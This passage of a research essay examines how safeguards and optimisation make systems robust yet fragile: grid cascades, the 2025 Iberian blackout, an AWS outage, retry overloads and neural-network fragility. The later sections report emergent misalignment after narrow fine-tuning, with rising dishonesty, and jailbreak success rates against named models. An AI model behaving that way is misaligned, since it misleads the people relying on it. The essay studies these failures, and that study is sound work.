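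Only 10.8 percent of the grid's links failed from overload in any simulation, and about 2 percent of the links accounted for roughly 85 percent of these failures. In any one condition of the grid, well under 1 percent of the lines were vulnerable on average; in Texas, the average was 48 lines. Cascades could still spread widely, and in one case three initial failures led to 254 more. Many other lines were not overloaded but lost power because failures elsewhere cut off their supply.

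The vulnerable lines were mostly in the densely connected core of the grid. Lines on branches with only one connection to the rest almost never overloaded, because diverted power can't flow through a dead end. Alternative routes keep customers supplied when a line fails, but they also expose other lines to the power it was carrying. Links between banks have a similar benefit and risk.

Yang and colleagues also found that the same three failures could have no further effect under one grid condition and start a large cascade under another. But large cascades were much more likely when the first failures were close to the vulnerable lines, and many of the same lines were vulnerable under different conditions. Someone who knows the flows and capacities can therefore identify many of the vulnerable lines in advance.

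Because failures tend to recur on the same lines, Yang and colleagues suggested using past failures to decide which parts of the grid to strengthen. Their simulations support this for cascades of overheating lines. The model includes faulty equipment and operator mistakes only as possible causes of the first three failures, so it can't be used to test whether stronger lines would help when these problems occur in the middle of a cascade.

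## Do safeguards themselves bring systems down?

An overloaded power line rarely burns out, because a protective switch disconnects it first. This saves the line but shifts its power to other lines, which may then overload too. Safeguards spread many cascading failures this way, and some researchers argue that each new safeguard also gives a system more ways to fail.

### Normal accidents and the complexity spiral

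The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known version of this argument in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. One of his main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened correctly to release excess pressure but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed while cooling water was escaping through it. They then cut back the emergency cooling because another instrument indicated too much water, and part of the reactor core melted.

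Perrow argued that complex interactions and tight coupling together make such accidents inevitable in the long run. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. Coupling is tight when each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. In a system with both features, small faults will sometimes combine in a way nobody has imagined and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a Norwegian review of six accident theories, contrasts these system accidents with component failure accidents.

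A new safeguard can make a system more complex and more tightly coupled. It needs its own sensors, logic and power supply, may link previously unconnected parts, and usually acts faster than a person can follow.

Alderson and Doyle describe the long-term result as a spiral. A machine that only had to work under ideal conditions would need a small fraction of the complexity of a real one, and most of the additional complexity is there for robustness. Once a machine is robust, people use it in new ways and places, where disturbances expose new fragilities. Engineers respond by adding more machinery, and the cycle repeats. For example, digital hardware has become so reliable that the main risk has moved from broken components to faulty software. Alderson and Doyle regard managing this spiral as a central problem for engineering, though they don't conclude that engineers should stop adding protection.

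Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage a system with both features well, because complex interactions require people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow strict rules set in advance. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, disputed this with field studies of what they called high-reliability organisations. On American aircraft carriers, planes land at short intervals on a crowded deck, yet serious accidents are rare. Crews follow a strict hierarchy in routine work but defer to whoever knows most when the pace rises, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

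This dispute is hard to settle by counting accidents. A good record may reflect good organisation or luck, and one can read almost any accident in a complex system as confirming Perrow. Carriers also have money and time for constant training, which many companies lack.

Frederick Wolf tested normal accident theory statistically in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). A follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), examined accidental releases of hazardous substances at 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997. The releases were related to the resources available to a refinery, and chance alone would produce a relationship this strong in only about one in a hundred samples. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process.

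Wolf's refinery study gives some support to both sides, since coupling seems to matter but managers may be able to loosen it. It does not show whether safeguards add risk, because Wolf compared refineries by their resources, not by how much protective equipment they had. A chemical release also need not be a system accident in Perrow's sense, because one corroded pipe can cause a release. Investigators' accounts of individual collapses give a closer view of what safeguards do.

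### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind. According to the panel's presentation, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the new element was excessively high voltage.

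Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an electrical flow that swings back and forth between equipment without delivering any net energy. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, so high voltages are common on sunny days. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains that local solar panels then meet much of the demand and the long-distance lines carry less. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, or by having power stations absorb more.

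The emergency plans in both countries dealt mainly with shortages of generation rather than high voltage. When power stations fail, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and automatic equipment disconnects customers until supply and demand match again. Each power plant had its own relay to disconnect it before high voltage could damage its equipment.

These relays had little or no margin between a permitted voltage and one at which plants could disconnect, according to the panel's findings as reported in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

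Power on the grid oscillated twice between 12:03 and 12:22, for three to five minutes each time. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure. They reduced Spain's exports and reconnected some internal lines, and the oscillations died down. But this left the lines carrying less power, so the voltage rose. The operators had also disconnected shunt reactors while the voltage was swinging low. They had to decide to reconnect them and then do it manually, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use.

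| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and voltages rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
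| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The relays spread the failure. Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a relay disconnected such a plant, the plant stopped absorbing reactive power, the voltage rose further, and other relays disconnected more plants. Each relay protected one owner's equipment but increased the danger to everyone else's. Some relays tripped at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass.

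The first disconnection may have happened while the main grid was still within its limits. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), the voltage on the 400 kV side was rising so fast that it probably pushed the 220 kV side too high before the transformers could adjust. In some places it rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds.

As plants disconnected, the frequency fell and equipment cut off customers under the emergency plans. The panel found that this equipment worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. EPRI adds that cutting off customers may have made things worse, because it can raise the voltage further when the grid's voltage is already too high.

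The panel also found that voltage control was inadequate. In its simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Wind and solar plants were technically able to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, but nobody required them to. Several large conventional power stations did have that duty but fell short of it. More inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The blackout therefore supports Perrow only in part. The relays and the load shedding behaved much as his theory would predict, but better voltage control, which is also a safeguard, would probably have prevented the blackout.

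The parties disagree about how much each contributed. EPRI, an American research institute, did its review for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain. EPRI emphasizes how the grid was run, noting that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled than on any earlier day of 2025. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), recommended enforcing generators' voltage-control duties and reviewing the relay settings that had caused incorrect disconnections.

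Portugal fully restored its grid at 00:22 the next morning and Spain at about 04:00, more than 15 hours after the collapse. Crews in several regions tried and failed to restart local power stations on their own, so they had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Telephone systems at some distribution companies and power plants had also failed.

Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, temporarily changed several operating procedures in October 2025 to strengthen the security of supply. CNMC (2026) announced further temporary changes in January 2026 to steady the voltage, with a review due within a year. The European panel, which has no enforcement power, recommended that reactors switch automatically, that wind and solar plants respond to voltage, that Spain keep to the 420 kV limit, and that emergency plans cover fast rises in voltage. The lower limit of 420 kV adds a margin without adding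 machinery. Automatic reactors and voltage control at many plants would add feedback loops, which engineers will have to tune so that they don't work against each other.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Six months later, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, began inside a safeguard. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it started at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in the Northern Virginia region.

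DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. Because machines are constantly added and removed, AWS updates these addresses automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one group fails.

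That night, two of the copies interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had made its check at the start and did not repeat it.
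4. The second Enactor then ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are many versions old. It deleted the plan that the slow Enactor had just applied, and with it every network address for DynamoDB in the region.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. With only one Enactor, this conflict could not have happened, but that Enactor would have been a single point of failure. AWS had protected against an Enactor stopping, but the one that caused the trouble was still working, only very slowly.

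Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. But EC2, the service that starts new virtual machines, did not recover with them. EC2 keeps a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that it has to renew every few minutes, and it starts new machines only on servers with a valid lease. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew them across the region at once. There were so many that renewals timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting the management machines to empty their queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

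New machines could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings, which led to a third failure. AWS regularly checks the machines that distribute customers' traffic and removes any that seem faulty, but it was now checking machines whose network settings had not fully arrived. Healthy machines alternately failed and passed these checks, so the system kept removing them and putting them back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic switch away from whole groups of data centres and took more healthy capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off this automatic switching, and the connection errors stopped.

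A smaller failure affected the website where customers report problems. The website moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass an account system if that system didn't respond. Instead, the account system "failed on", in Doyle and colleagues' phrase. It responded with invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate customers.

Most services were back by 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after the start, although the addresses had been missing for only 2 hours and 37 minutes. Some customers' data warehouses were unavailable until 4:05 the following morning.

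AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the conflict and add protection against wrong plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove at once, to slow incoming work when queues grow long, and to test how EC2's management system recovers from a failure. The cap on removals applies no matter why the checks fail, so it should help against causes nobody has thought of. The extra protection for DNS plans guards against a known failure, so it is closer to another step in Alderson and Doyle's spiral.

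### How a short overload sustains itself

EC2's lease problem was a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its trigger is gone because the system's own reactions sustain it. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this kind of failure in 2021, drawing on cases at Facebook. They argued that engineers should look for the cause in the feedback loop that sustains the overload, since many triggers can start the same loop.

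Retries are a common example. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 600. If a request gets no answer within a second, the customer's program sends it again, up to three more times. This protects very well against isolated faults. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four fail only once in a hundred million requests.

Now suppose that 1,500 new requests arrive in one second. The server takes them in order, and the queue grows so long that by the time the server answers, the customers' programs have given up and sent their requests again. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that if more than 1,000 requests arrive in a second, counting repeats, they all fail.

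| Second | New requests | Retries | Total attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 | All succeed |
| 1 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 | All fail |
| 2 | 600 | 1,500 | 2,100 | All fail |
| 3 | 600 | 2,100 | 2,700 | All fail |
| 4 | 600 | 2,700 | 3,300 | All fail |
| 5 and later | 600 | 1,800 | 2,400 | All fail |

The surge lasts one second, but the server never recovers. From the fifth second on, each second brings 600 new requests and three sets of 600 retries. The server runs at full capacity but answers only requests that customers have already abandoned. Without retries, the 1,500 requests in the surge would fail, and the server would work normally again a second later.

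Retries keep the server overloaded only if it also wastes work, which in this example it does by answering requests too late. If the overloaded server still answered 1,000 requests per second in time, only 500 would fail in the first second and 100 in the next, and then the overload would end.

With four attempts per request, the trap exists whenever the normal load is above 250 requests per second, a quarter of capacity. At 600, the server has 40 percent of its capacity to spare and its performance shows no sign of the danger. Once trapped, it can recover only at a much lower load than it could handle before. If engineers admit only 240 new requests per second, the total, including retries, falls to 960 in the fourth second and all of them succeed. The engineers can then restore the normal load of 600. AWS's engineers did much the same when they limited new work and emptied the queues.

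Lexiang Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports in 2022 and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of them. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade were metastable failures. The pattern recurs, but we can't tell from incident reports how often retries do more harm than good, because successful retries don't prompt reports.

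### When the error-handling code is wrong

Programmers also write code that runs only when something goes wrong. In 2014, Ding Yuan and colleagues published a study of 198 user-reported failures in five widely used data systems, including Cassandra and HBase. In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, meaning those that affected all or most users, the software had correctly signalled a non-fatal error, but the code meant to handle it did the wrong thing. Sometimes the programmer had left that code empty or had written only a reminder to finish it later. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58 percent of the catastrophic failures.

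A small error can normally become a catastrophe only if the code for handling it fails, so faulty error handling will be involved in most catastrophes even if that code works nearly every time. The 92 percent figure therefore does not mean that programs would be safer without error-handling code. The figure is still a reason to test this code, because it seldom runs in normal use and its faults can stay hidden for years. Ariane 5's shutdown rule was a fault of this type, although it came from the specification.

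### Had anyone warned of it?

Spain's authorities had known about high voltages for years before the Iberian blackout, which ENTSO-E nevertheless describes as the first of its kind. By January 2025 the regulator had spent almost a year on a trial that paid industrial customers to help reduce them. In CNMC's *Resolución de 21 de enero de 2025* (2025), which extended the trial, the grid operator describes overvoltages as something that usually occurs. EPRI found that high voltage had disconnected generators and customers on several occasions in earlier years.

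Others had warned of the danger more directly. Brussels Signal's *Spain ignored numerous warnings about blackouts due to renewables* (2025) cites a January 2025 report in which a regulator said that voltages had come close to the permitted limits and sometimes exceeded them. In February, the grid operator's parent company told investors that plants might disconnect in the short term because of the large share of renewable energy. The operator had also asked for rules requiring renewable plants to help control voltage, and according to UKERC it was still waiting for approval when the blackout happened.

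Power Magazine reports that the panel found the causes very similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that a separate ENTSO-E investigation also blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia.

In the terms used for design envelopes, high voltage was a known risk that the authorities had not yet dealt with, although a remedy was also known. The full cascade was closer to a surprise. As far as the published record shows, no one had foreseen that disconnections would follow one another fast enough to bring down the grids of two countries in under 90 seconds. As with Ariane's overflow, whether the event counts as unforeseen depends on how precisely one describes it.

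The hazard behind the 1998 explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, was foreseeable. Engineers have a standard method, the hazard and operability study, for systematically identifying what could go wrong in a plant. According to *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), the plant's operator had done such studies for only some of Longford's risks, although its parent company, Exxon, was already analysing the same kinds of risk.

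AWS's report calls the defect latent and mentions no warning about the conflict between Enactors. But AWS had already seen a failure like the later part of the outage in September 2015. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how storage servers kept repeating requests to an overloaded internal service, and engineers had to pause those requests before they could add capacity.

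These cases can't show how often someone has warned of a disaster, because they aren't a representative sample. Hindsight also distorts the count. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who weren't told the outcome, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

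The number of warnings creates a related problem for investigators. Suppose a grid operator receives 50 serious warnings a year, and one comes true every 20 years. Anyone who searches the files after the disaster will find the warning that came true. But it was one of 1,000 the operator received over those 20 years, and the other 999 came to nothing.

Some of the evidence on the Iberian blackout has this weakness. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) describes calls in which technicians reported irregularities from January 2025, but few people would have gone through those recordings if the grid had held. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025* dates the first alarm to 31 January but explains that watching the voltage over time is not enough to detect the instability. It proposes new measures, such as how fast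 the voltage changes, so the alarm is much clearer now than it was to the operators that day.

The repeated overvoltages are stronger evidence because the authorities had recorded them before the blackout and thought them serious enough to pay for a trial and draft new rules. A fair test of foresight would use only documents written before the event, and would also count the warnings that proved wrong.

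### The collapses that nobody reports

Studies of failures also leave out the occasions when a safeguard worked. ENTSO-E's expert panels have a legal mandate to investigate major incidents, and AWS's published list of summaries covers only disruptions to its services.

Suppose a safeguard meets 1,000 faults, each of which would bring the system down. It stops 990 and misses 10. It also acts twice when nothing is wrong and causes a collapse each time. The system therefore collapses 12 times, and each time the safeguard either failed or caused the collapse. Without the safeguard, the system would have collapsed 1,000 times, but someone who reads only the records of the 12 collapses could easily conclude that the system would be better off without it. Judging the safeguard requires knowing how many faults it stopped, and people usually don't record that number.

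Reporting rules can hide near misses too. On the day of the blackout, the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above its nominal level for 16 seconds. European rules count this as a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, according to a section of the panel's report copied in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The oscillations earlier that day did not meet any reporting criterion either. If the grid had recovered at the last moment, the official statistics would have shown no voltage violation in Spain. The panel recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator in normal operation. This would catch faulty relay settings early and reveal some near misses that the reporting rules leave out.

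Even in the Iberian blackout, some protective actions probably prevented greater harm. The relays that disconnected power plants also shielded them from high voltage, which can wreck equipment that takes months to replace. When the lines to France disconnected, Spain and Portugal lost their last outside support, but the disturbance barely affected the rest of Europe beyond a small area of France near the border. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, which was all the demand in both countries.

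## Are trained neural networks robust yet fragile?

Engineers chose the settings of Spain's relays and wrote AWS's clean-up routine, so investigators could read the settings and code to find out what had gone wrong. A neural network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors on a large set of examples, so there are no hand-written rules to read. Some networks outperform people under the conditions they were trained in but fail after a change that people would hardly notice.

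### Training as optimisation

Training minimises a neural network's average error over the training examples. If examples of type i make up a share p_i of the data and produce an average error l_i, this average is the sum of all the p_i × l_i, the same sum that Doyle and Carlson's designer minimises. Rare types therefore carry little weight, and missing types carry none, so the training data act as the network's design envelope. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the conditions in which the network is used.

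To count as robust yet fragile, a neural network must keep working under the variations in its training data but fail under another change that is small by some independent standard, such as how much it affects people's performance or how many weights it alters. Doing worse on harder inputs is not enough. Carlson and Doyle's theory also requires that optimising for expected conditions makes the network perform worse under unexpected ones than a differently trained network would. Many experiments show that networks fail outside their training conditions, but far fewer include that comparison.

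### Changed pictures

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and neural networks sort pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Three well-known networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when the colours changed, but worse under every other distortion tested, including blur, rotation and noise.

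They then trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each network was far better than people at recognizing pictures with the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on pictures with random black and white specks did close to no better than guessing on pictures with a random amount added to each pixel, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve this. Networks trained on every distortion except one kind of noise did well on everything they had trained on, but scored only 11 to 14 percent on the missing noise, where guessing would give about 6 percent and a network trained on that noise scored above 70.

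This partly supports Carlson and Doyle's stricter claim. Compared with ordinary training, training on one distortion made networks slightly better at handling a few others and worse at handling some. Specialising did some harm, but the bigger problem was that it mostly didn't protect against other distortions. These networks are from 2018 and learned from far fewer pictures than current ones.

An attacker can do more damage than random noise by searching for the worst change within some limit. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained networks to sort small colour pictures into ten categories. An ordinary network classified 95.7 percent of the undisturbed pictures correctly, but none of the attacked ones. A network trained against tiny changes to every pixel classified 71.0 percent correctly under that attack. The table shows the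 share classified correctly when the attacker could use the more damaging of two kinds of change on each picture.

| What the network trained against | Attacker uses tiny changes everywhere or large changes to a few pixels | Attacker uses tiny changes everywhere or shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Tiny changes everywhere | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Only the other kind of change | 53.1% | 0% |
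| Both kinds | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Protection against large changes to a few pixels also worked well against tiny changes everywhere, but protection against tiny changes helped little against large ones. Training one network on both kinds worked best, though it scored about five percentage points below what separate networks achieved against the harder of the two attacks. It was also weaker against combined attacks. When the attacker combined a small rotation with small pixel changes, its score fell from 65.7 to 56.0 percent.

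### Unusual opponents

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, so its training opponents all played much as it did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Training it took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

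Amateurs beat the winning program at Go. It defeats KataGo by luring it into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. People had played against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

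KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers. In the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns learning for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table includes the amount of search, which is roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

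| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo without a defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with added ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attackers still used rings, which differed from the earlier ones in ways that hardly matter to a human player. One exploited an unrelated weakness and won 91 percent of its games against a KataGo version trained on ring positions, although it won less often when KataGo searched more. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, but that training a new attacker often takes only a small fraction of the computation used to train the defended program.

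The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional design is an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spots never exposes them. If they are right, KataGo is fragile because it trained against too few kinds of opponent, even though it played an enormous number of games.

### Removing a single weight

A change can also affect the network itself. *SparseGPT* (2023) showed that a careful method can remove at least half of a large language model's weights with very little loss of accuracy. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing one badly chosen weight can do far more damage. They tested Llama-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on several sets of questions.

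| What they removed from Llama-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.1% |
| One particular weight | 35.1% |
| The 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% |

Without that one weight, the model produced gibberish. The weight creates an extremely large signal in an early layer, and connections that skip over layers carry it unchanged through the rest of the network. The weight also helps keep the model from rating very common words as more likely than meaningful ones. Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. With the weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0 percent. Restoring the large signal by hand recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must affect the model in other ways too.

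This resembles the contrast between random failure and attack in a network with hubs. If someone deleted 7,000 of the 7 billion weights at random, the chance of hitting the critical one would be about one in a million.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing between one and six weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no effect. This is weak evidence for their inference that the vulnerability is not universal, because Yu and colleagues locate critical weights by the signals those weights produce and had already shown that size is a poor guide.

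How much a model loses also depends on which ability is measured. In OLMo-7B, removing two weights increased the standard measure of text-prediction error more than 4,000-fold, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The model could often still pick the right answer from four, even though it could no longer write.

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, which are subnetworks that each process only some of the text. In a small test of four such models, *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) found critical weights only in Qwen3-MoE. The other three kept writing coherently after Wesel removed the weights most suspected of being critical. Wesel suggests, but did not test, that training spread the work more evenly among the experts in those three. However, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*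 reports that openly available models of this type commonly have a very small number of pivotal experts, so a model without a single critical weight may still depend on a critical subnetwork.

### A little more training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could also make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

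*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B with risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and honesty on a separate test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Adding an honesty signal from the original model to the altered model's internal activity cut the misaligned rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent and raised honesty above its original level. The correction therefore worked better on honesty, which it targeted, than on behaviour in general.

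The damage varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it answered that question afterwards. If this holds up, developers could identify some of the vulnerable questions before they fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

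### Do size, variety or thinking time help?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of model size well. OLMo-7B kept much of its multiple-choice accuracy after losing its critical weights, while the smaller OLMo-1B did not. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this difference to capacity, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are at least as large as OLMo-7B, dropped to chance accuracy.

Newer models aren't always more robust. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attempts to get forbidden answers from Anthropic's language models succeeded 5.76 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent against Fable 5 and 8.19 percent against its update, Fable 5.1. The rate was higher for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 partly because the update refused less often. It answered 76.4 percent of a matched set of hostile requests, compared with 56.1 percent for Fable 5.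 For one type of attack, the two models' success rates were much closer when the researchers counted only answered requests. For another, the rate rose from 0.42 to 7.63 percent, and refusals did not explain the difference.

The gap between targeted and random damage may also widen as tasks get harder. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied programs that learn card games by self-play and then lose access to some of their moves. Removing moves chosen by an adversary had 2.2 times the effect of removing moves at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times the effect in a related game with 5,531 states. Further training did not help the programs recover.

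More varied training helps, but attackers can often find another weakness. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model against an attacker that kept learning. This cut the success rates of three types of attack from 45.0, 48.8 and 61.6 percent to 7.2, 10.0 and 25.3 percent, respectively. The training focused on attacks like the first two, and the defence was weakest against the third.

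*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* shows more directly that a weakness can move. The 2025 study attacked a small neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Training the network on the attacks lowered their success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent, but also reduced the network's normal accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. A newly trained attacker then had 96 percent fewer successes at the original weak point, but found another that accounted for most of its successes.

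Game-playing programs can be trained against a varied group of opponents instead of through self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with the fighting game Street Fighter. Most programs trained against varied opponents were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but no method reliably produced a program that opponents could not exploit.

The evidence on thinking time comes from Go. Letting the undefended KataGo search about 2,400 times as many positions reduced the attacker's win rate only from 97 to 72 percent, and each move then takes more than an hour even on a powerful home computer. Extra search helped more after the nine rounds of training, but the benefit depended heavily on the attacker. One new attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096, while another still won 42 percent at 65,536. Language models that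 reason at length do not search a tree of moves, so these results are weak evidence of how much thinking time would help them.

### Why are they fragile?

One explanation is that networks rely on patterns people don't use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary pictures contain many faint patterns, which they called non-robust features, that predict the right category but that a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they altered pictures slightly so that a network would put them in the wrong category, and then labelled them with that category. A person might see a dog labelled "cat". Networks trained on these pictures still did well on normal, correctly labelled ones, so the faint patterns must carry real information.

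Later work limits this explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are truly useful, reasoning that if they were, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some successful attacks exploit blind spots in one network's weights instead of using these patterns. Another network trained on the same data may not share those blind spots.

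Another explanation is geometric. A picture consists of thousands of numbers, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large effect. Tramèr and Boneh analysed a simple model of this, in which a classifier has to tell two categories apart. One strong feature, with a value of +1 or −1, indicates the right category 90 percent of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features averages only 0.02 in the direction of the right category, with a standard deviation of 1.

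The weak features sum to 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 in favor of the right category, on average. The standard deviation of the sum is √10,000 = 100, so it indicates the right category 97.7 percent of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.04 toward the wrong category moves the average by 400, from 200 in favor of the right category to 200 in favor of the wrong one.

| What the classifier uses | No attack | Attacker changes every feature by 0.04 | Attacker changes one feature by 2 |
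|---|---|---|---|
| The weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| The strong feature | 90% | 90% | 0% |

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in this model no classifier can average better than 50 percent accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Like Bode's integral, this is a real trade-off under stated conditions. They warned that real data are much more complicated, so such proofs don't show that every network must be fragile. They suspect that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that behave somewhat like the weak features.

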